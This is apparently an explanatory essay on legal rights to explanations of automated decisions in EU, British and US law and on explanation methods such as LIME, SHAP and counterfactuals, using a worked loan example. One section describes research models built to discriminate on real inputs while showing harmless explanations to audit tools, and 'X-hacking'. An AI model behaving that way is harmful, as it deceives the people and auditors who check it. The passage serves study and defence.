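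A company may also avoid the duty to explain a decision by having a person genuinely review it. The Amsterdam appeal court held that Article 15 requires an explanation only of solely automated decisions. Metikoš prefers the wider reading that Austria's authority adopted in 2020. He argues that software may play a crucial part in a decision that a person finally makes, and that the person affected then has just as much interest in knowing how the software worked. The SCHUFA ruling does not help the loan applicant if a loan officer treats the score of 4 as one consideration among several.

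There is a reasonable case for treating decisions reviewed by a human differently from fully automated ones. A careful reviewer can correct a mistake before it harms anyone, whereas an explanation usually arrives afterwards and leaves the affected person to get the mistake corrected. Lawmakers may want to reward companies for employing careful reviewers. But the people affected can't easily tell a careful reviewer from a token one, and they lose the explanation that might have helped them do so.

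### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 removes this incentive, but only for decisions about people who find work through apps. These workers can ask for an explanation of any decision "taken or supported by" an automated decision-making system, so a platform can no longer avoid explaining by adding a human reviewer. The platform must also provide a contact person with the competence and authority to discuss the reasons. If it restricts, suspends or closes an account, it must give written reasons by the day this takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply.

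Under these rules, the drivers in Amsterdam could have obtained reasons without first arguing about what happened in Kraków. The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close an account, which rules out the automatic suspensions behind the 2026 fine. A platform could still try to satisfy that requirement by having someone click "confirm", but the driver would already have written reasons and could use them to show that nobody had checked the facts.

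All but four EU countries missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to write the directive into national law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws by 1 December (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*), and the fourth country appears to be Lithuania. About half of the others were debating bills. In Germany, the upper house of parliament was still asking the government for a draft law that autumn (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026, *Employees without Employers*).

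The delay matters because a directive normally gives people no rights against a private company until their country has put it into national law. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps. In 23 of the 27 EU countries, most of these workers still have to rely on the GDPR or existing national law for an explanation. The British drivers who brought the Amsterdam cases will not benefit even when the remaining countries act, because Britain has left the EU.

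## The AI Act's right to explanation and other recent statutes

Outside platform work, a European company can still avoid the GDPR's duty to explain by having a person make the final decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation in some of those cases. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 to regulate AI systems according to their risk. Most of its duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, but Article 86 binds the decision-maker, which the Act calls the deployer.

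Legislators added the right late in the drafting. The consumer federation BEUC recalls in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it had campaigned for the right. According to a critique published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right entered the Act with little discussion of its implications.

### Which decisions count

Under the official text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies only when the deployer made the decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. The annex covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice, but Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure, such as software that controls a power grid. Credit scoring counts as an essential-services system. The software that suspended Uber's drivers would count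 as an employment system, and so, probably, would the software that scored Houston's teachers if a European school used it.

The software must also be an AI system, which under the Act means that it infers from its input how to produce an output. If an employee of the invented lender had chosen the weights 2, −3 and 1 by judgement, the formula would fall outside the Act. If a statistician had fitted them to past loans, lawyers could argue either way. The 5,101-parameter network is clearly an AI system. A person's rights under the GDPR and American credit law do not depend on whether the software is an AI system.

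A provider can also declare that its Annex III system is not high-risk because it performs only a minor task, such as preparing files for an assessment. Kowalski (2026) explains in *AI Act* that the provider makes this judgement itself. Systems that profile people, including those used for credit scoring, can't be exempted this way, but a rejected job applicant might lose the right to an explanation because of a classification they never heard about.

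According to the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a system's classification depends only on its intended purpose, so adding a human reviewer does not change it. This removes much of the incentive to employ a token reviewer, though a deployer could still deny that its decision was "on the basis of" the system's output. BEUC's summary describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on the output, a word that does not appear in Article 86. If a court read "mainly" into the article, a company could again argue that its employee had given the score little weight.

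The AI Act's right to explanation may have a gap when a credit agency runs the model and sells only the score. The lender makes the decision, but it could argue that the agency is the one using the AI system. The CJEU closed a similar gap in the GDPR by treating the score itself as a decision, and it might do the same under the AI Act.

Finally, the decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider the impact harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the person's own view counts, a loan applicant does not have to prove discrimination before asking why the lender refused. A deployer might still refuse to give an explanation to someone who can't name any right at stake. A refused borrower could name the ban on discrimination or, following BEUC, consumer protection. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights covers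 both.

### What the deployer must explain

The deployer must give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Suppose the invented lender's network gives an applicant a low score. A loan officer who is free to overrule the score reads the file, then refuses the loan because of the applicant's debt and because their job contract ends in three months.

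To explain the system's role, the lender should say that software scored the application, that the officer saw the score before deciding, and how much weight officers normally give it. The main elements of the decision would include the job contract, even though the software did not use it. Under the Amsterdam appeal court's reading of the GDPR, this applicant would get no explanation, because the officer's review was genuine.

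Article 86 sets no deadline for giving an explanation and provides little guidance on how detailed it must be. A lender might therefore try to comply by saying only, "Software advised our employee, and the main elements were income, debt and credit history."

BEUC argues that the CJEU's judgment in CK's case should prevent this. The GDPR and Article 86 both use the word "meaningful", and the Court held that an explanation must enable people to use their other rights. But the Court was referring to the right to contest an automated decision, and Article 86 includes neither that right nor human review. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, a person can then complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The authority can investigate whether the lender broke the Act, but a complaint is not an appeal against the refusal.

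A lender that bought its model may be unable to explain it without help. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to give deployers the information they need to interpret the output. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that providers attach a card to each explanation, stating which conclusions the explanation does and does not support. The deployer could use the card to write its own explanation for the person affected.

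### Exceptions and overlap with other EU law

EU law, or national law that complies with it, can make exceptions to the right. A country could presumably use such an exception to let the police withhold how a risk score influenced an investigation.

Article 86 also applies "only to the extent that" other EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC reads this as excluding Article 86 wherever the GDPR's right to an explanation applies. But the words "to the extent" suggest that Article 86 could still cover whatever the other law leaves out, such as an account of the loan officer's part in the decision. On either reading, the GDPR takes precedence for solely automated decisions, and the Platform Work Directive will take precedence for people who find work through apps.

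AlgoSoc argues that the right "lingers in the shadow" of its GDPR equivalent. That criticism is fair for an automatic loan refusal, but less so when a recruiter rejects a job applicant after reading an AI system's ranking, or when a university turns down a student with similar help. If the recruiter really made the decision, Article 86 may be the job applicant's only source of an explanation.

### Whether the right already applies

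The wording of the Act suggests that people have had the right to an explanation under Article 86 since 2 August 2026. Article 113 makes that the general start date and then lists exceptions. The AI omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, changed that list. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the main rules for high-risk systems (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3) will not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and is not in the amended list, which is set out in Holistic AI's *Article 113*.

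The opposite reading, that the right does not apply until the high-risk rules do, also has some basis in the text. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes Annex III systems high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. Until December 2027, a company can argue that no system is legally high-risk yet.

A rejected applicant could reply that anyone can already check whether a system is listed in Annex III, and that legislators who wanted to postpone Article 86 could have added it to the exceptions. Commentary aimed at companies gives little help. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* covers what started on that date and what did not, but does not include Article 86 in either group.

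Another amendment may matter more in the long run. Under the new Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that were already on the market before the postponed date only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. A lender that started using its network in November 2027 and never significantly redesigned it might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

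The preamble to the omnibus describes this rule as a grace period that lets providers keep selling an unchanged product without new certification. That suggests the legislators were not thinking about explanations. But the rule covers the whole Act apart from its bans, and a company's lawyers will surely cite it. They may also dispute whether retraining a model on new data is a significant change.

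A rejected job applicant can therefore cite Article 86 today, but the employer has two reasonable arguments for ignoring the request. Even a willing employer may lack the information to answer, because the provider's duty under Article 13 does not apply yet either. The applicant may also have nowhere to complain. When the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, updated *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* after the omnibus, it found that several countries had not yet appointed the authorities that will supervise AI systems.

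### The Consumer Credit Directive

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which has applied since 20 November 2026, gives people refused a loan a better option. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that the directive displaces Article 86 altogether in credit scoring, because the directive already provides a right to an explanation.

Its Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. Górski notes that this is a much lower bar than the GDPR's. Applicants can use it even if a loan officer genuinely reviewed their file, or if the lender treated a credit agency's score as one consideration among several.

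The lender must explain the assessment clearly and comprehensibly, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The applicant can also give their view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The applicant who repaid the €10,000 needs both the explanation, which should reveal the debt figure, and the review, which makes someone at the lender responsible for correcting it.

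The directive also limits what lenders may consider, requiring them to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about the person's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. If an American lender rejected an applicant because of the age of their car, it would only have to state that reason, but a European lender would also have to be ready to show that the car was relevant to the applicant's finances.

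The term "logic" is as vague here as in the GDPR, and Górski proposes to interpret it broadly. He compares a bank that uses a score with a Polish judge who hears an expert witness. The judge usually follows the expert, but may not justify the judgment merely by citing the expert's conclusion. A bank should likewise set out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual terms, and an argument that connects them to the refusal.

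This is close to the justification that Vredenburgh thinks people are owed. Unlike a list of weights, it would help someone who doubts that a factor should count at all. But a bank could write a convincing argument for a refusal that its software made for other reasons. A judge's written reasons are open to appeal, whereas an applicant can't see whether the bank's argument matches its model. A justification should therefore supplement a faithful account of what the software did.

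The directive covers consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages, for which Article 86 may still be needed. Like the Platform Work Directive, it depends on each country's national law.

### Britain, Colorado and California

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026, let organisations make most solely automated decisions without meeting one of the EU's three exceptions. Strict limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must give people information about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

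"Information about the decision" does not have to include the reasons for it. A refused applicant who wants reasons has to use the older right of access, which still covers the logic involved. British courts may consider the CJEU's judgment in CK's case but do not have to follow it. The new safeguards also do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, so the dispute over whether Uber's reviewers in Kraków were meaningfully involved could be repeated in London.

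Colorado's SB 26-189, by contrast, covers refusals that software helped bring about, even if an employee made the final decision. It replaces a 2024 AI law that the state had postponed, and will apply from 1 January 2027.

Rules from California's privacy agency take effect on the same day. They cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare in which software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. The rules, including the duty to explain, do not apply if an employee knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is stricter and clearer than the British one.

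Californians can ask how the software used their data to produce its output, and how the business used that output to reach a decision. They can also refuse to have the software decide, unless the business offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. The rules cover lending, but they will help borrowers less than job applicants and tenants. The state's privacy law exempts data covered by a federal financial privacy law, including most of what a bank collects about a loan applicant.

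| Law | Trigger | Who must explain | Content | Human review | Start date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of an Annex III high-risk system, with a significant effect that the person considers harmful | Deployer | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not included | 2 August 2026 by the text; 2 December 2027 on the other reading |
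| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing | Lender | The assessment, with the logic, risks, significance and effects of the processing | On request | 20 November 2026, through national law |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The organisation that decides | Information about the decision | On request | 5 February 2026 |
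| Colorado, SB 26-189 | A refusal that software helped to bring about | The organisation that decides | The software's part in the refusal and the data behind it | On request, along with correction of wrong data | 1 January 2027 |
| California's privacy rules | A significant decision in which software replaces human judgement, or nearly does | The business that decides | The logic, the output and how the business used it | An appeal, if the business does not let people opt out | 1 January 2027 |

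### The proposal to change Article 22

EU law may soon move partly towards British law. In November 2025, alongside the AI omnibus, the Commission proposed a second law that would amend the GDPR. In August 2026 a European Parliament committee had yet to decide on it, according to Kowalski, who expected further negotiations after the decision. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* likewise describes the GDPR amendments as under negotiation.

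The proposal would reword Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The three exceptions would stay, but a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. Someone refused a loan could no longer argue that the lender did not need to automate the decision because its staff could have read the file. The proposal would keep the right to human intervention and the right to an explanation that the CJEU found in Article 15.

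Another amendment in the same proposal could make explanations even harder to obtain. It would let a company refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The drivers in Amsterdam wanted Uber's data partly to prove that they were employees. A company in Uber's position would probably call that an abuse, and the drivers would have to defend their motives in court before they could challenge the software.

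### Wider rights or lighter duties

BEUC wants the Commission to publish guidelines that make Article 86 more demanding. It says deployers should explain every decision with legal or similarly significant effects, whether or not the person asks. A deployer that thinks it owes no explanation should have to give its reasons within a short, fixed time. BEUC also wants a clear way for people to complain under Article 85 when an explanation suggests a breach of the Act.

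The case for explaining decisions without being asked is strong, because people seldom use rights they have to discover for themselves. A rejected job applicant, for example, may not know that an AI system ranked them. The duty to give reasons for refusing an explanation would also be useful while Article 86's start date is in doubt, because companies would have to say which argument about timing they rely on.

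BEUC goes further and wants the explanation to help people recognise whether the deployer used biased data, failed to validate the system or neglected human oversight. This is too much to expect from a letter to one person. The loan applicant can check a debt figure but cannot judge a validation study, and few companies will admit a breach to a customer. An authority that can inspect the system is much better placed to find such failures, if the country has appointed one.

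The EU's legislators justified lighter duties in the preamble to the omnibus by saying that technical standards were late, that many countries had not set up their authorities, and that companies would therefore face a heavier burden than expected. These are good reasons to postpone the certification of high-risk systems, but weaker reasons for leaving people without explanations, since a lender can cite a €10,000 debt in an explanation without a European standard.

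Companies have a stronger case when they complain that the laws overlap. A bank that refuses a loan in Vienna may have to consult the GDPR, the Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act, which apply under different conditions and describe the required explanation differently. BEUC also thinks that people should not receive fragmented or contradictory answers depending on which law they cite. The simplest remedy would be a single letter that satisfies all three laws. This is feasible for a loan refusal, because a letter detailed enough for the CJEU, with a paragraph on the employee's role in the decision, would probably meet the other requirements too.

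It is harder to say whether explanation duties stop companies from using better models. Górski cites research in which banks preferred simple models that were accurate enough, and reports the same from his own experience. If simple models predict well enough, banks lose little by complying with the duties. But the banks may have chosen them partly because regulators expect explanations, and in that case the duties lead banks to refuse some applicants whom a more complex model would have approved.

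## Feature attributions: explaining a decision by weighing its inputs

A lender can print a three-term formula in its refusal letter, but not a network with 5,101 parameters. Developers who have to explain such a network usually turn to feature attribution, which scores each feature's positive or negative contribution to an output. The most popular tool is SHAP. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) reports that it had been downloaded 193 million times by February 2024, compared with 1.5 million for a package that produces counterfactual explanations.

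SHAP and LIME, an older alternative, need no access to a model's internal workings. They feed the model inputs, record the outputs and infer which input features mattered.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one person

The computer scientists Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME in 2016. To explain the refused applicant's score, the software goes through these steps:

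1. It makes many copies of the applicant's file and randomly changes the income, debt and credit history in each.
2. It runs the lender's model on every copy and records the score.
3. It gives more weight to copies that closely resemble the applicant.
4. It fits a short weighted sum to these scores.
5. It reports the weights in that sum as the explanation.

The weighted sum is a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the real one for applicants similar to this one. If the real model is the loan formula, the surrogate reproduces it, with weights of 2 for income, −3 for debt and 1 for history.

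With other models, the result depends on how far the copies can differ from the original, and there is no obviously correct limit. Suppose the lender deducts a flat three points from anyone who owes €5,000 or more, and nothing from anyone else. The applicant owes €10,000 and still scores 4. If all the copies have debts between €8,000 and €12,000, every one of them loses three points, so LIME gives debt a weight of zero. If the debts range from nothing to €20,000, the weight is negative.

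Because LIME changes the inputs at random, two runs can give different weights for the same applicant. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) gives LIME 1 out of 5 for stability.

### Shapley values: dividing up a shortfall

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, adapts a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the features are the team, and the amount to divide is the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of a comparison group. The share of feature j is

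φ(j) = sum over all J of [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J with j added) − v(J) ]

In this formula, d is the number of features, J is any set of features that does not include j, and |J| is the number of features in J. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The term v(J) is the average score when the features in J have the applicant's values and the others have values from the comparison group. The second bracket is therefore the change in the average score when j also takes the applicant's value.

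The first bracket is a weight. We can switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time, in any order. The weight is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the features in J come before j.

In the earlier example, the average applicant gets 7 points for income, −1.5 for debt and 4 for history, a total of 9.5. The calculation for debt has four parts:

| Features already switched (J) | Weight | v(J) | v(J) with debt added | Change |
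| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/3 | 9.5 | 8 | −1.5 |
| Income | 1/6 | 8.5 | 7 | −1.5 |
| History | 1/6 | 6.5 | 5 | −1.5 |
| Income and history | 1/3 | 5.5 | 4 | −1.5 |

The weights add up to 1, so debt's share is −1.5. The same calculation gives −1 for income and −3 for history. The three shares add up to −5.5, the difference between 4 and 9.5. An American lender may use these same shortfalls to choose its reasons for refusal.

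The change is the same in every row because the formula is linear, so a given debt lowers the score by the same number of points whatever the applicant's income or history. The long formula then reduces to the applicant's points for a feature minus the average points for that feature. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that this shortcut works for any model that scores each feature separately and adds up the results.

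It fails when features interact. Suppose the lender deducts four more points from anyone who both owes at least €10,000 and has less than two years of history, and nobody in the comparison group meets either condition. The deduction appears only when the second feature switches. Each feature comes second in half the orders, so each gets half the deduction, −2 points, although clearing the debt would recover all four.

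An exact calculation also soon takes too long as the number of features grows. Three features form 8 sets, but 100 features form about 10³⁰, and each set requires an average over the comparison group. For many models, the software therefore tries only a sample of the sets and estimates the rest. Sovrano and colleagues warn that these approximations can make the result less faithful.

### Four correct attributions of one refusal

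Even for the simple loan formula, where nothing needs estimating, the methods give different results:

| Method | Income | Debt | Credit history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME (points per €10,000 or per year) | +2 | −3 | +1 |
| Shapley values, compared with all applicants | −1 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Shapley values, compared with applicants who just pass | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Removing one item at a time | +6 | −3 | +1 |

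All four rows are correct. LIME's weights measure how the score would change if a feature changed slightly, while Shapley values reflect how the applicant differs from other people. The two Shapley rows differ only in the comparison group, which determines whether debt appears at all, as it did with the American lender's reasons.

In the best-known study of conflicts between attribution methods, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, and the data scientists consulted for the study tended to resolve such disagreements with improvised rules of thumb. More recent work has found that a single method can also be unstable. Günther and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Hwang and colleagues on the multiple explanations that SHAP can give.

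A court or regulator can reduce the problem by prescribing the method, as the Bayreuth court did with the calculation in the last row. European law generally leaves the choice of method to the company.

### Models built to deceive and explanations chosen to please

In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest company can hide discrimination from both LIME and SHAP, though more easily from LIME. This works because both methods test a model on artificial files, many of which describe people who could hardly exist, such as someone with €80,000 of debt and no credit history. The researchers trained a detector to tell real files from artificial ones, then built a model that discriminated on real files and used a harmless feature on artificial ones. In one experiment on COMPAS data, the model judged real people by race, but the explanations often pointed to an irrelevant feature that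 the researchers had added.

Researchers are still looking for defences, as in *SHLIME* (2025). A regulator can catch this particular fraud without an explainer, because the model refuses more people of one race and a table of its real decisions by group would show that.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises experiments on neural networks in which a barely noticeable change to an input left the prediction almost the same but greatly changed the attribution. The attributions came from methods that measure how steeply the output rises or falls around an input.

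Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that attributions fail in adversarial situations, where the company giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. The company picks the model, the method, its settings and the comparison group, and there is usually no single correct attribution to check the result against. It can therefore get a convenient explanation without lying. For example, a lender that would rather not discuss debt could choose the third row of the table.

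The company can also start earlier, by training many models of similar accuracy and keeping one whose explanations look harmless, which Sharma and colleagues called "X-hacking" in 2024. Outsiders would struggle to notice this. Robi Bhattacharjee and Ulrike von Luxburg proved that auditors who check people's decisions and explanations for contradictions may need to collect an enormous number of them, especially when the model uses many features, because each explanation covers only a small region around one person.

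### What an honest attribution can tell the applicant

Günther and colleagues state the problem more generally, without assuming bad intentions. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other cases more than the decision alone does. By this test, a letter that explained a score of 4 by repeating that the score was 4 would be faithful but uninformative.

Two models can produce the same attributions for an applicant but respond differently when the applicant's debt changes. In the loan example, if half of all applicants owe €5,000 or more, the original formula and the version that deducts a flat three points for such debts both give the applicant a score of 4, an average of 9.5 and Shapley values of −1, −1.5 and −3. If the applicant then pays off €6,000, the score rises to 5.8 under the original formula and the lender refuses again, but under the other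 version it rises to 7 and the lender grants the loan. The explanation doesn't help the applicant tell which model the lender uses.

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP explanations are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, which can apply any number of tests before giving a score. An applicant's Shapley values depend only on the model's average score and its scores for cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant, such as a debt of exactly €10,000. A deep enough tree can treat those cases separately. So whatever explanation the applicant receives, and whatever scores a finite group of other people receive, some tree would produce both. The proof assumes exact Shapley values, and the result still holds if the applicant collects explanations from any finite number of other people.

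The same explanation becomes informative if the applicant knows that the tree's depth is limited. A tree with at most three yes-or-no tests per decision can give at most eight different scores, so it has much less room for a branch that applies only to that applicant.

This result concerns only what an applicant can conclude with certainty, and the paper leaves probable conclusions to later research. An applicant who assumes that the lender's model is reasonably smooth will often guess correctly what it would do with a slightly smaller debt, but has no evidence for that assumption. The lender usually has such evidence, and Günther and colleagues suggest including it with the explanation, for example by describing how complex or stable the model is. In the flat-deduction case, one more sentence in the letter would be enough: "We deduct three points for any debt of €5,000 or more."

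### Rudin's alternative: a model that needs no explainer

In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called on lenders and courts to stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable models instead. She argued that an explanation that matched a complex model in every case could replace the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the people who rely on it can't tell which.

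Rudin disputed the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, arguing that this is often untrue for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as incomes and debts. One of her examples is a short list of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS.

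That comparison is damaging for COMPAS, but it doesn't show whether complex models are worthwhile in lending. Rearrest is hard to predict by any method, so a complex model can do little better than a simple one. A lender with years of detailed payment records might gain more from complexity. If a complex model made one fewer mistake per hundred applicants, a lender with 100,000 applicants would avoid 1,000 mistakes, some of them refusals of people who would have repaid.

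Górski reports that banks prefer simple models, which suggests that the gain from more complex ones is often too small to matter to them. The fairest rule would make the lender measure that gain. A lender that wants to use a network could train the best simple model it can on the same data, then show the regulator how many decisions the network would change and how many mistakes it would avoid. Without a clear gain, the lender would have little excuse for relying on approximate explanations.

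A refused applicant may be unable to read even an interpretable model. For example, a decision tree up to ten yes-or-no questions deep can have 1,024 endpoints. State and colleagues point out that models experts regard as interpretable may still need explaining to ordinary customers.

### What lawyers make of the output

State and colleagues asked experts in European data protection law to assess explanations of a refused loan. They contacted about thirty people, received nine usable questionnaires and interviewed six experts. In the questionnaire, participants took the role of a bank's legal adviser. The bank's model, a large collection of decision trees trained on German credit data, classified 81.5 per cent of test cases correctly.

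Each participant saw a SHAP chart of the model as a whole and two of three explanations of the individual refusal: a SHAP chart, a set of counterfactual examples or a pair of rules. They did this for one customer whom the bank had rightly classed as high-risk and one whom it had wrongly classed that way. The experts wanted much the same information in both cases.

The participants thought the general SHAP chart did little to explain the refusal. One said that a user "would need additional training" to interpret it. Another suspected it was misleading, because it gave the impression that moving money from a savings account to a current account would improve the chance of a loan. The individual SHAP chart did somewhat better. One participant found it "too difficult for me", while another thought it at least showed customers where to inquire further. The group was evenly split on whether it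 would help someone contest the refusal, but most considered it inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. The researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR.

The study used nine hand-picked experts, so it can't show how common these views are among lawyers. The conditions were also unusually favourable, since the researchers assumed that the bank explained its decisions voluntarily and truthfully. Part of the difficulty was presentation, as several participants asked for plain text instead of charts. Better writing would help with that, but it wouldn't add information missing from the attribution.

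Sovrano and colleagues judge SHAP more favourably. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties and compared the ratings with what they think the AI Act requires. For Article 86, they looked for explanations that are faithful, stable, reasonably hard to manipulate and short. SHAP came first with 0.8 out of 1, and their formula gives LIME 0.4.

The ranking is a reasonable guide for a developer choosing between the two, but weak evidence that SHAP satisfies the law. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements of earlier studies. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers then changed every one. The ranking held when they varied the weights of the legal requirements, but they did not vary the ratings. SHAP's full marks for including every feature that influenced the output are doubtful, because in the third row of the table above the exact Shapley value for debt is zero, even though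 debt lowered the applicant's score by three points. Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not prove compliance.

Other researchers have also found it hard to match the methods to the law. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) examines what European law requires of explanations, and a 2026 review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber calls the mismatch a "translation gap". *An Uninterpretable Right* attributes the mismatch to a basic difference between legal and machine reasoning, and describes rights to explanation as reassuring but misleading. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues call XAI a risky tool for protecting people's rights.

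According to Górski, the gap exists because developers made these methods to find faults in their own models. He distinguishes how someone reaches a decision from how they justify it. Telling an applicant that being 55 "contributed 40%" to a refusal is similar to a judge describing which neurons fired, which nobody expects a judge to do. In his earlier research, lawyers were unsure what to do with passages that software had marked as important, because they were used to facts, evidence and arguments. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) also favours explanations in the form of arguments, though it offers this as a hypothesis.

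Górski is right that a percentage is not a reason, but it does show that the model used age, a fact that a bank writing its own justification might prefer to leave out. Górski accepts that such knowledge could support a discrimination claim. Attributions are therefore less useful as explanations in a letter than as leads for someone who can investigate further. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) finds LIME of limited value for contesting a decision.

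## Counterfactual explanations: changing a decision and contesting one

A refused applicant who learns that debt lowered their score by three points still doesn't know whether a smaller debt would have brought approval. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that companies explain every automated decision this way, including favourable ones and those in which an employee took part. In one of their examples, a loan applicant earning £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough for approval.

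In "Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box", Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued that an explanation should help people understand a decision, contest it if it was wrong, and find out what to change to get a better one next time. They believed the GDPR gave nobody a binding right to an explanation, so they looked for a type that would place little burden on companies. A counterfactual identifies a change in a person's data that would have led to a different decision. It doesn't describe how the model works and reveals few trade secrets. The CJEU later suggested that providing this information might be enough under the GDPR.

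The applicant who scored 4 could have reached the required 6 with €10,000 more income, about €6,667 less debt or two more years of credit history.

### How the software finds the nearest alternative

With a network, nobody can read such changes off a formula, so software has to search for them. It leaves the model alone and looks for an altered file, x′, that makes this sum as small as possible:

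λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real file, f(x′) is the score of the altered file, y′ is the target score, and d is the distance between the two files. The first term, weighted by λ, penalises missing the target, and the second penalises changing the file. The software repeats the search with a larger λ each time until the altered file scores close enough to 6.

The distance has to combine euros and years. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the median absolute deviation (MAD) of that feature:

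d(x, x′) = sum over all features k of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

To get the MAD for income, the software takes a group's median income, measures how far each person's income is from it, and takes the median of those gaps. A change therefore counts as small if people in the group often differ by that much.

Suppose three lenders use the same loan formula but have different customers:

| Lender | MAD of income, debt and history | Distance: €10,000 more income | Distance: €6,667 less debt | Distance: two more years | Nearest |
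| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | €10,000, €10,000, 4 years | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | History |
| B | €5,000, €10,000, 1 year | 2.00 | 0.67 | 2.00 | Debt |
| C | €20,000, €5,000, 2 years | 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.00 | Income |

Each lender would give the applicant different advice, and none of it would depend on how hard it is for the applicant to earn more or repay a debt.

The distance formula also affects how many features change. Adding up absolute differences, as above, tends to produce an alternative that changes only one or two. If the software instead squared the differences and left out the scaling, the nearest alternative would be €2,857 more income, €4,286 less debt and about seven more weeks of history, which is harder to explain and to act on.

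Wachter and colleagues got worse results on data about American law students. A small neural network predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. With unscaled squared distances, the counterfactual for one white student required a grade-point average of 8.4 to reach an average prediction, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. With the MAD distance, the same student needed only a better exam score. For the two black students in the sample, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that race had no effect, because it includes only some of the features that mattered.

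### What a person can change

A counterfactual in which someone is white or ten years younger can reveal discrimination, but that person cannot act on it. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as the ability to get the desired decision from a fixed model by changing features a person can act on. Their software allows changes such as gaining a doctorate, but not losing one or becoming younger. For a linear model, it finds the easiest permitted change that would get the desired decision, or proves that none exists. They suggest that American lenders add a list of such changes to their refusal letters.

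The loan formula gives everyone recourse in theory, because income has no upper limit. But a person with no income, no credit history and €50,000 of debt scores −15, and would need to earn €105,000 a year to be approved. Ustun and colleagues therefore also measure the difficulty of a change by how many percentiles a person would have to move within the population.

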